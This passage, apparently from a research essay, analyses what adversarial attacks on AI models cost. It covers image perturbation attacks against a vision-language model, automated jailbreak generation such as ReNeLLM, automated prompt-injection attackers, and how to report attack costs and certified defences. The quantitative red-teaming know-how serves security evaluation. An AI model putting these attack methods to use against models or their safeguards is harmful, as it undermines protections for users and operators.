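The $21.30 figure is very uncertain because it is based on one success in 100 pictures. Even so, a price without a perturbation budget would be of little use for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because allowing changes four times as large cuts the price of a success by a factor of about 70.

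An attack with a lower success rate can cost less per success. Using 61 queries instead of 121 lowers the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70% to 59%, but it also lowers the API cost per success from $0.30 to $0.18. An attacker who needs one particular picture to work would still pay for the extra queries.

The API charge also leaves out computing time. M-Attack, the method from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, makes no queries to the target while it prepares a picture. It succeeds against Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 9% of the time, but it needs just 1.12 minutes of computing per picture, or about 12 minutes per success. The newer attack needs 9.1 minutes per picture, or 13 minutes per success, on top of the 30 cents. M-Attack is therefore cheaper for an attacker who doesn't mind failures. But it fails about ten times for each success, so the newer attack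 becomes cheaper once a failure costs the attacker more than about three cents.

### When prices fall

The price of an attack can go out of date quickly, sometimes within a single study. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* also tested a version that sends its 121 questions to an open model on the attacker's own machine. This removed the API charge and lowered the success rate by only four to six percentage points. Stopping the search early cut the computing time per picture from 6.35 to 3.28 minutes and lowered the success rate by another percentage point.

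Labour may get cheaper in the same way. In He and colleagues' 2026 tests, an open model with 7 billion parameters wrote and revised the jailbreak prompts for several attacks. One of these, ReNeLLM, succeeded on an average of 98.7% of requests across five target models, with about four calls to the target per request. In tests of indirect prompt injection, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade makes hundreds of attempts that people would otherwise write. None of these tests measured how long the same work takes a person, so they don't show how much labour the automation saves.

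Costs also differ between attackers. A spammer may already own thousands of accounts, and a company that trains models already has the hardware. What attackers lose if they are detected varies even more. A ban could end a small firm's business but hardly trouble a criminal who buys accounts in bulk. A single dollar figure doesn't show which attacker's costs it describes, and a high figure doesn't mean a system is protected against an attacker who doesn't have to pay it.

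Reporting the quantities behind a cost estimate lets readers recalculate it when prices change. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend publishing both the total number of queries and the number flagged, so that readers can use their own values for c₀ and c_flagged. The same approach works for other attacks. A study could report 121 queries, a budget of 16/255, a 70% success rate and nine minutes of computing, followed by the cost at that month's prices.

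A certified defence's guarantee can also be expressed as both an abstract budget and a cost. If a proof shows that inserting 150 training examples can't change a model's answer, that holds whatever insertions cost. But an attacker needs 151 successful insertions to exceed the guarantee, which would cost $151 at an assumed $1 each and $15.10 at ten cents each.
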